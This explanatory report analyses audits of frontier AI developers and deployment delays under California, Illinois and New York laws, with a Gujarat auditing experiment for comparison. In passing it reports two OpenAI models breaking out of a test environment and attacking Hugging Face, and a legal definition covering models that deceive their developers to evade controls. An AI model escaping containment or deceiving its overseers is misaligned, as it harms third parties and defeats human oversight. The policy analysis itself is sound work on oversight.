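# Recurring audits of legal limits on AI development, and delays between discovering a capability and deploying it

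## Audits of legal limits and delays before deployment: the basics

Recurring audits and deployment delays are two ways of supervising companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). In a recurring audit, an outside party checks at regular intervals whether a developer does what the law or its own published commitments require. A deployment delay is the time between when a developer learns that a model has a capability and when it lets a given group use it. Supporters of both hope to catch misuse without halting progress in AI. Misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks, fraud or weapons work.

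Whether that is possible is an open question. A company can keep working while it is audited, and a delay can hold back one finished model while research on the next continues. But a delay also keeps a useful tool from people who would have used it well, and auditors take up engineers' time and see trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that audits cost more when auditors aim for greater certainty. The case for accepting these drawbacks starts from a shortage of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a "legislator's dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench a policy that does not work, but waiting too long may leave society exposed to serious harm.

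Most of the laws at issue cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. US state laws need a more precise definition, so they use the amount of computing used in training. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Brundage and colleagues prefer to count any model whose performance is within a year of the best, because capability bears more directly on risk than computing does. With a computing threshold, however, a developer can usually work out before training begins whether the law will apply.

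### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January. Training sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do, though the developer can test saved snapshots during training. At this stage, an auditor could compare the computing logs with what the developer has declared and check who can copy the weights.

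Training ends in early March, and the developer's staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. On 15 March they discover that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Every delay is measured from that date. An auditor could ask which tests the developer had promised to run, whether it ran them, and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the score.

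On 5 April the developer's engineers begin to work with the model. This is internal use, meaning that only the company's staff and systems have access. On 7 June the developer opens the model to a few dozen organisations that maintain browsers, operating systems and banking networks, so that they can repair weaknesses before the public can use it. This is early access for defenders, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a real example. General release, when any customer or member of the public can use the model, follows on 15 September. The model has had three deployment delays: three weeks for staff, twelve weeks for defenders and six months for everybody else.

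Developers divide the sequence differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and a safety review that a model must pass before moving to the next stage. Such a review is a natural place for a delay, and it leaves records that an auditor can read.

The legal meaning of "deploy" can be narrower than the everyday one. In California's law, to deploy a model is to make it available to a third party, and lending it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count. The imagined developer would therefore not have deployed anything in April, when its engineers started work, and probably first did so in June. Brundage and colleagues treat internal use as a form of deployment, since a model can cause harm or be stolen before any customer sees it. California does require large developers to send its Office of Emergency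 Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the law sets no waiting period. A developer must publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it, so it can release both at once.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model with open weights. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor see what people do with them. A delay can therefore be useful only before release.

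### Audits, evaluations and monitoring

Testers evaluating the imagined model might report that it refuses 98 of every 100 requests to attack a named company's network. An auditor also needs facts about the developer that can't be learned from such a test, such as whether customers get the version the testers saw, whether a copy without safeguards sits on an internal server, and whether the managers who approved the release had read the results. To find out, the auditor may need to interview staff and read board minutes, approval emails and access logs. Brundage and colleagues list all of these among the sources a company might open to an auditor. They warn against "abstraction error", the mistake of judging a whole organisation by a test of one component.

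Monitoring means watching how people use a model once they have access to it, for instance by scanning requests for signs of an attack and investigating suspicious accounts. The developer normally does this itself because it holds the records. An auditor can check that the monitoring works and that somebody acts on the alarms, but will rarely be the one who detects misuse.

The three overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors run their own evaluations as well as check the company's claims, and some outside evaluators now work so closely with a developer that they see much of what an auditor would. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. The agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* provide some of this access. OpenAI offers the assessors source code, training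 data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But the assessors have been asked to study models and safeguards, not to certify that OpenAI obeys the law.

The case for using outsiders is that a developer's own safety staff, though they know the systems better, work for a company that wants to release on schedule. Brundage and colleagues see this as a structural conflict of interest that puts pressure on the safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. They point to tests by British and American government institutes that found problems, which developers then fixed before release. These tests are fair evidence that outside testers find problems, but weaker evidence about audits, because the institutes were evaluating models rather than companies.

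Timing is the harder problem because AI systems change so often that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend periodic audits for things that change slowly (such as how a company makes decisions), extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated checks for whatever changes daily. In the imagined case, an auditor who came once a year, in December, would examine the April decision on internal use eight months after the engineers had started work. The audit might still deter a careless decision, because managers would know that somebody would read the file, but it could not stop one. A delay takes effect when the decision is made, but without an audit, outsiders have only the developer's word for when the delay began.

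### Three kinds of legal limit

A legal limit is any binding rule on how an AI model may be built, used or released. This excludes voluntary agreements. For example, six large technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for independent external auditors, but it is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

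The simplest legal limit is a ban on a use or practice. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that nearly all US states prohibit sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. Such a ban mostly binds the person who makes or spreads the image. The police learn of violations from victims or platforms, and an audit of the company that trained the model would seldom reveal them. Audits are more useful when the ban covers something the company itself might do, such as training on data it has no right to hold.

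A condition on release forbids a developer to release a model until a requirement is met, such as obtaining a licence or completing a test. Such conditions usually cause a delay. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing and testing before deployment as preventive measures, which they think are most valuable where harm is hard to reverse or comes too fast for a remedy. They worry, however, that prevention requires predicting the harm, and that for a technology with so many applications, the prediction may be wrong and the rule too broad.

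Most current frontier AI laws instead require developers to follow a published safety plan. California's law requires a large developer, one with yearly revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The statute lists ten subjects for the plan, including the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use, but leaves most of the substance to the company. For example, a developer must describe how it decides that a capability is dangerous, but the law sets no threshold. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same core duty, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds a similar pattern of assessment and disclosure in parts of the European Union's AI Act.

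An auditor under such a law often tests whether a company kept its own promises. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the companies hold much of the technical knowledge. *Trust but Verify* describes an approach in which they design their own precautions and public bodies check the results. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI promised that a system with "High" capability in a dangerous field would have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment. If the law requires a company to follow a plan containing such a promise, the promise becomes a condition on release. But the company wrote that condition and is the first to interpret its key word, "sufficiently".

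Auditing a developer against its own promises is less useful when it has promised little. Brundage and colleagues concede that checking trivial claims has limited value, so they want auditors to apply outside standards too. Developers can also change their plans. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). California allows this if the company publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. An auditor therefore has to establish which version was in force on the day of each decision.

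The California plans also need not cover most misuse, because the law requires them to address only catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs at every step appears to fall outside it, however large the loss. A company may promise more in its plan, but the law does not require it to.

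Not all of these laws provide for audits, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits of developers' compliance with "their own safety protocols", starting in 2030. The enacted law does not include this requirement. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

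### What a delay can reveal about misuse

Between March and September, the imagined developer can learn a great deal about what its model could do. Its testers can act as attackers and measure how many flaws the model finds in an hour and how well the safeguards hold. But criminals don't have accounts yet, so the testers cannot learn who will want to use the model for harm, how often, against whom, or with what trick that no tester thought of. Actual misuse can be observed only once people use the model, and only if someone monitors that use.

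Companies' documents treat these as separate kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, monitoring after release, and investigations of serious incidents as different sources for its risk assessments.

The stages between testing and general release reveal less about misuse than one might expect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI then suspended access and wrote new tests. But those failures were faults in the model's behaviour, and no user had set out to do harm. Early access for defenders has a similar limitation. The developer picks organisations that it trusts not to misuse the model, so it learns less about misuse when it picks well.

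So a delay mainly gives defenders time to repair software and the developer time to strengthen its safeguards and build the monitoring it will need in September. How useful that time is depends on whether attackers can get a comparable capability another way, such as from a rival's model or a stolen copy. If a competitor releases an equally capable model in May, the first developer's customers still have to wait another four months, but the delay does much less to hinder attackers.

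## Illinois: an annual audit of AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the companies that build frontier models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, after the House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, but its text already sets out much of what an auditor may see, what the public will learn and how much a violation can cost.

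Most of the Act follows a template that California and New York had already adopted. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. Illinois's main addition was the audit.

### What developers must do

The Act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large developer. Its heavier duties, including the audit, apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a very capable model with investors' money can therefore avoid the audit until its revenue reaches the threshold.

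From January 2028 a large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework on the same terms as in California. It must review the framework at least once a year.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. As in California, developers may publish the report on the day of release, so the requirement causes no delay. Before a large developer may develop or deploy a frontier model in Illinois, the only document it must have on file is a disclosure statement, which lists its addresses, main owners and contacts but includes nothing about the model's safety.

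Developers must also report to the state between releases in two ways. Large developers must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency the same regular summaries on internal use that California requires, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

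The definition of such an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar attack injured nobody and cost well under $1 billion, Illinois would probably hear of it within 72 hours only if it met the deception criterion.

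### The audit, step by step

A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor then receives access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect its secrets or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Caution is reasonable with a file that describes how to defeat a model's safeguards, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of emails with the framework in force when each was sent. The Act provides no procedure for settling a dispute over access. An auditor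 who is refused access can at least disclose this in the final report, which must describe the information reviewed.

The audit covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements about risk. It does not have to cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the Act. An auditor might discover that a company skipped a promised test of whether its model could help with biological weapons, or released a model without a safeguard that its framework required. The auditor would have little reason to look for customers using the model for ordinary fraud, since the framework only has to address catastrophic risk.

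The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase that the Act does not define. Suppose a framework requires twelve tests before each release and the company runs eleven. If the missing test concerned a minor matter, most auditors would probably find substantial compliance. If it was the only test for biological weapons, one auditor might fail the company while another passed it and recorded the omission as a "material deviation", which the report must describe and explain. The list of deviations is therefore more useful to readers than the overall verdict. A company that passes can still be penalized, because the penalty clause applies to any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without the word "substantially".

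The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority, and recommend improvements where there are deviations.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act permits redactions there too. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the 30 days begin whenever the report arrives.

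### How long a breach waits

If an audit takes place every January and a developer breaks its framework on a random day of the year, the next audit is six months away on average. If the auditor then needs two months and the developer takes its full 30 days to publish, the public learns of the breach an average of about nine months after it happened.

This assumes that the auditor finds the breach at the first attempt. If each audit has a probability *p* of finding it, the average number of audits needed is 1/*p*. The first comes after six months on average and each later one after another twelve, so the average wait in months is:

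6 + 12 × (1/*p* − 1)

If each annual audit has an even chance of detecting a violation, the average wait for detection is 18 months. It may be longer, because an auditor who missed something once may miss it again for the same reason. A manager who knows the audit date can also take a risk just after it, when the wait for the next audit is longest.

New models come out more often than annual audits. One developer released three frontier models between June and November 2026. An auditor arriving the following January would examine a June decision seven months after it was made, when two newer models were already on the market. The finding could still lead to a penalty or improve the next release, but it would come too late for most of the people the first model had put at risk.

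Shortening the average wait to one month would require audits every two months, six times as often as Illinois requires. The extra reviews after major releases that Brundage and colleagues propose would be cheaper, but the Act doesn't require them. Evaluators with continuous access could shorten the wait further.

Employees can also report concerns between audits. The Act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report violations to the state, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

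### What became of New York's limit on release

New York's law originally included an audit requirement and a limit on release, but the final version has neither. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called RAISE, required a yearly independent audit in language that Illinois later largely repeated. It also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from specified causes. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for development, testing and legal compliance, so the limit could have applied months before any customer had access.

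The audit disappeared before the legislature voted. The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in 2025 kept the limit on release and let the attorney general seek a court order as well as penalties, but contained no audit. (The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives a different history, in which New York first passed an audit requirement and then removed it.)

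New York then dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026. Under the new text from the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, and must follow the process it has described.

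Hochul's objection was reasonable. The original bill gave no test for when a risk became unreasonable, so developers would have had to guess and auditors would have had no agreed measure to apply. But lawmakers could have kept the limit and defined it more precisely. Now, a New York developer whose framework permits a reckless release can proceed with it without breaking this part of the law. However, the amended Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting duties, so the Act's requirements may grow after it takes effect in January 2027.

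California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require audits or set a general limit on model releases. BillTrack50 puts the law's maximum civil penalty at $1 million.

| Law or bill | Yearly outside audit | Ban on unreasonably risky release | Maximum penalty (first violation; later ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE as introduced, 2025 | Yes | Yes | 5%; 15% of the cost of training compute |
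| RAISE as passed, 2025 | No | Yes | $10 million; $30 million |
| RAISE as amended, 2026 | No | No | $1 million; $3 million |
| California SB 53 | No | No | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | No | $1 million; $3 million |

### A small penalty for a large company

Illinois's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. These are 0.2% and 0.6% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a company becomes a large developer. A company with that revenue earns $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours and $3 million in a little over two days. A company with a hundred times as much revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes.

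New York's first draft would have avoided this problem because its maximum penalty rose with the cost of the computing used to train a developer's frontier models. At the draft's threshold of $100 million in computing costs, the maximum would have been $5 million for a first violation and $15 million for later ones.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time. If a thorough audit cost more than that, a company that cared only about the penalty would save money by skipping it. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and private individuals cannot bring claims under the Act.

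A bad report could be far more expensive indirectly. Cooley warns clients that audit findings may become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and the Act leaves other laws in place. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which depends on a special AI law. An auditor's signed finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules would be useful in such a case. This gives companies a reason to take the audit seriously, but also to redact as much as they can and avoid putting candid assessments in writing.

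### Can a weak plan pass?

The best argument for the Act is that companies would no longer be the only judges of their own compliance. A dispute in California shows what can happen when they are. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which the company believed it could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it had relied on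 substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

The Midas Project had to argue from published documents, which don't show when OpenAI adopted its reading of the ambiguous passage. An Illinois auditor could ask for the test results, the advice of OpenAI's internal safety group and any emails that show this. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if staff had read the passage that way for months than if somebody had proposed the reading in the week of the release.

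The same dispute also supports the main objection to the Act, that a developer can write a weak framework and pass. An auditor who accepted that the wording was ambiguous could reasonably find substantial compliance. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described California's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", and Illinois has the same minimum. Audits may make this worse, because a cautious lawyer will prefer a promise to "consider appropriate testing", which a company can hardly break, to a promise to run a specific test by a specific date.

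The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the audit, considers its modest scope an advantage because an auditor can check whether a company kept its commitments even while experts disagree about how to measure safety. Supporters also argue that publication puts some pressure on developers. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Act to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Customers and journalists can see when a framework contains few meaningful commitments, and a developer with such a framework can still be liable for materially misleading claims about its risks. The review of internal controls may also reveal that a safety team has no power.

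These replies show that the audit would be worth something even with a poor framework, but developers would still have an incentive to be vague. The NYU centre itself warns that auditors cannot meaningfully check promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and it wants other states to set standards for the frameworks. New York's first draft had a simpler remedy, which was to require developers to state their commitments in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had kept them. Illinois could add that requirement without deciding how safe a model has to be.

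Industry groups made a different objection, that separate state laws are costly to follow. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argues that conflicting state laws will hurt start-ups. This is a weak argument against the Illinois audit, because it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and the law that requires it closely matches those of two other states. Illinois would also let developers comply through a federal law instead, if that law required equivalent or stricter audits.

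Stokes's association, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress also called the audit premature, because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to undergo the audits, endorsed the bill anyway. The NYU centre answers that the 2028 start date leaves time to prepare and that a legal requirement will create demand for auditors. That is plausible, but demand alone will not produce a good method. The Act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the centre agrees the field still has to develop.

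## California: who may audit, and who pays the auditor

Industry groups complained that Illinois was requiring audits before anyone had certified auditors or settled their methods. California has started with the auditors instead. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and sets rules on their independence. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors as "independent verification organizations".

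Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to undergo audits. SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 regulates only the auditors, and SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, does not require audits either. The legislature did pass an audit requirement in SB 1047, which would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

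### Registering the auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the statute reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The rule covers any AI system, not only frontier models. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* mentions a new state law requiring self-harm protocols for companion chatbots that children use, and a firm hired to check compliance would presumably have to register. A laboratory that only measures how well a model writes malicious code probably would not, because it evaluates the model rather than the company's compliance.

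To register, auditors list their certifications and the California laws they audit against, describe their services in up to 500 words, and file a standard operating procedure that names the standards they use. The state publishes all this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It does not examine the auditors, although the law requires the people assigned to an audit to have the necessary skills between them.

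The independence rules are more demanding. Auditors must refuse work if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review a system they helped build. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law dropped that rule, so they can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

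Licensed accountants count as meeting these rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Other auditors who violate the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general.

The audit report goes to the company. It must describe any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would show a reader where the company had refused to cooperate. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a company can keep an unfavorable report private. The auditor keeps the report for ten years, and officials can ask for information if somebody reports the auditor for misconduct.

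### Recognising the experts

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become an independent verification organisation. Applicants will have to describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must write procedures for suspending organisations that lose their independence or misrepresent their work. Recognised organisations will report to the agency and the legislature every year on their own methods, governance and funding, so legislators will learn very little about the companies from these reports.

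BSA, a software industry group, argued in August 2026 that the state should determine where independent verification is necessary before building a system for it. It also feared that early recognition would favour particular methods in an immature field. The second objection is stronger, since a method the state has approved may be hard to replace even if it measures the wrong thing, although SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The argument for waiting is weaker because large developers will need auditors in Illinois from January 2028 whatever California decides.

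### What an audit is worth in court

A developer might still volunteer for an audit in the hope of reducing its liability. Suppose fraudsters use a model to empty a hospital's bank accounts, and the hospital sues the developer for failing to take reasonable care. SB 813 says that an audit performed under a standard identified through the new system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The developer could offer the audit as evidence that it had been careful. The hospital could reply that the audit was shallow, or that the developer had ignored its findings.

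Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more legal protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave them civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private, state-designated body had certified. Under that version, the hospital would have lost as soon as the developer produced its certificate. Another early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, so the court would have assumed the developer was careful unless the hospital proved otherwise.

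It is uncertain how much the final wording will help a developer. A law-firm summary on Mondaq calls its exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to an audit having taken place, not to its verdict, so a company with a bad report could also cite the audit. It would then have to explain what it had done about the deficiencies.

The legislature was probably right to weaken the protection, although doing so gave companies less reason to volunteer. If a certificate could defeat a $500 million claim, developers would have a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. They have less reason to do so when a jury can consider how thorough the audit was.

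### The executive order and its expert group

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. According to Mondaq, the agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and open the registry during 2027 instead of by January 2029. Registration still does not become compulsory until 2029.

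The order also gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend stronger measures. The ideas listed by TheWrap include requiring frontier companies to host a verification organisation on site to conduct regular audits and evaluations, and having such an organisation verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already produce under state law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order asked for advice on emergency shutdown mechanisms but did not require companies to install them.

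Four experts advised the state: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Its proposals go far beyond the September laws. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

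The report favours continuing oversight. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes licensed verification organisations that would turn the state's standards into tests, carry out ongoing assessments, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* do not include a requirement to station evaluators inside companies. Evaluators can do much of their work remotely, but someone in the building is more likely to hear about a risky decision before it appears in any document.

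None of this is law. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

### When the audited company pays

Both September laws let a company choose and pay its own auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest. SB 813 allows verification organisations to charge market rates but bans fees that depend on the result. Illinois has a similar ban.

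A ban of this kind prevents the crudest arrangement, in which the auditor earns more for a favourable report. It does nothing about the next contract. Suppose that a company renews its auditor's contract each year with probability *r*, and never returns once it has gone elsewhere. The auditor can then expect this many further audits:

*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*)

If a lenient auditor has a 90% chance of being rehired each year and a strict one has a 50% chance, the lenient auditor can expect nine more audits and the strict one can expect one. At $1 million an audit, strictness costs the auditor $8 million in expected fees, even though no single fee depends on an audit's result. The loss would be smaller for a firm that could easily find other clients, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

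Evaluators say they feel pressure to keep the goodwill of AI companies. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Rif Saurous, who works for the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing of "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. Both remarks concern access as much as money, since even an evaluator who charged nothing would need the company's permission to return.

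Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because leniency can ruin their reputation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. But leniency hurts an auditor's reputation only if somebody discovers it, and under AB 1405 the client may be the only reader of the report. The bond market is a less comforting precedent. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, which Anthropic has endorsed.

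### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested a version of that proposal on factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required certain polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit, in which a private firm measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI company does under the California laws.

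Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so plants could not pick lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. They also sent a second team to repeat some measurements soon after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew that these checks would happen but not where. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the second team's.

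Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, and independent measurements showed that many of those plants were above it. Auditors under the new rules were far less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their emissions, and the heaviest polluters cut theirs the most. The plants probably did so because they had more to fear from the regulator once they could no longer count on a false report.

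Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the rules caused the improvement. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, which makes the evidence weaker for any single rule. A state that copied only one of these changes could not count on the same effect.

California has copied very little of it so far.

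| | Gujarat experiment | California's laws of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool | The company |
| What the fee depends on | Nothing at first; later, accuracy | Not on the result, for recognised organisations |
| Who repeats the work | A second team, for a sample of readings | Nobody as a matter of routine |
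| Who receives the report | The regulator | The company |

The November recommendations come closer. According to CalMatters, they propose that the state consider assigning auditors itself, and that it license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill. Assignment would matter even if companies still paid, because a company could not offer its auditor future contracts. The report also proposes a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, not to a pool for paying auditors.

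### Pollution readings and judgements about AI

An emissions reading is a number that can be compared with a legal limit. If two competent teams measure the same chimney in the same month and get very different results, someone has probably made a mistake or lied. AI auditors often have to give an opinion instead, for example on whether a safeguard is "sufficient" or a missing test was important, and two honest auditors can disagree. A bonus for matching the second team's conclusions might therefore teach auditors to guess what that team will say.

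Measurements of AI are also less settled than measurements of pollution. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the setting of the test. Chimney readings have a related weakness, because a plant can run cleanly on the day of the visit, but inspectors can measure its pollution on any other day. If catastrophes from AI are rare, as we hope, the state may wait many years to learn whether an auditor's reassuring opinion was correct.

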